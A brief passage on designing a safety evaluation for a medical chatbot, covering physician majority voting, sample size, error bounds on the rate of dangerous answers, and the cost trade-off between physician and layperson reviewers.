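The test answers are not used in training. If each physician judges an answer correctly 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. Two hundred answers are enough to notice a big problem but not a small improvement. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish 5% from 4%. Even if the physicians found no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as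 high as 1.5%.

The exact amounts are a matter of judgement and depend heavily on the price of expertise. If physicians cost $400 an hour, the same 400 hours of their time would cost $160,000. The developer would then do better to have the chatbot cover fewer subjects than to shorten the test. For a chatbot that only rewrites clinic letters in plain language, most of the money could go to laypeople, because patients can say whether they understand a letter and a physician only has to check that its meaning hasn't changed.
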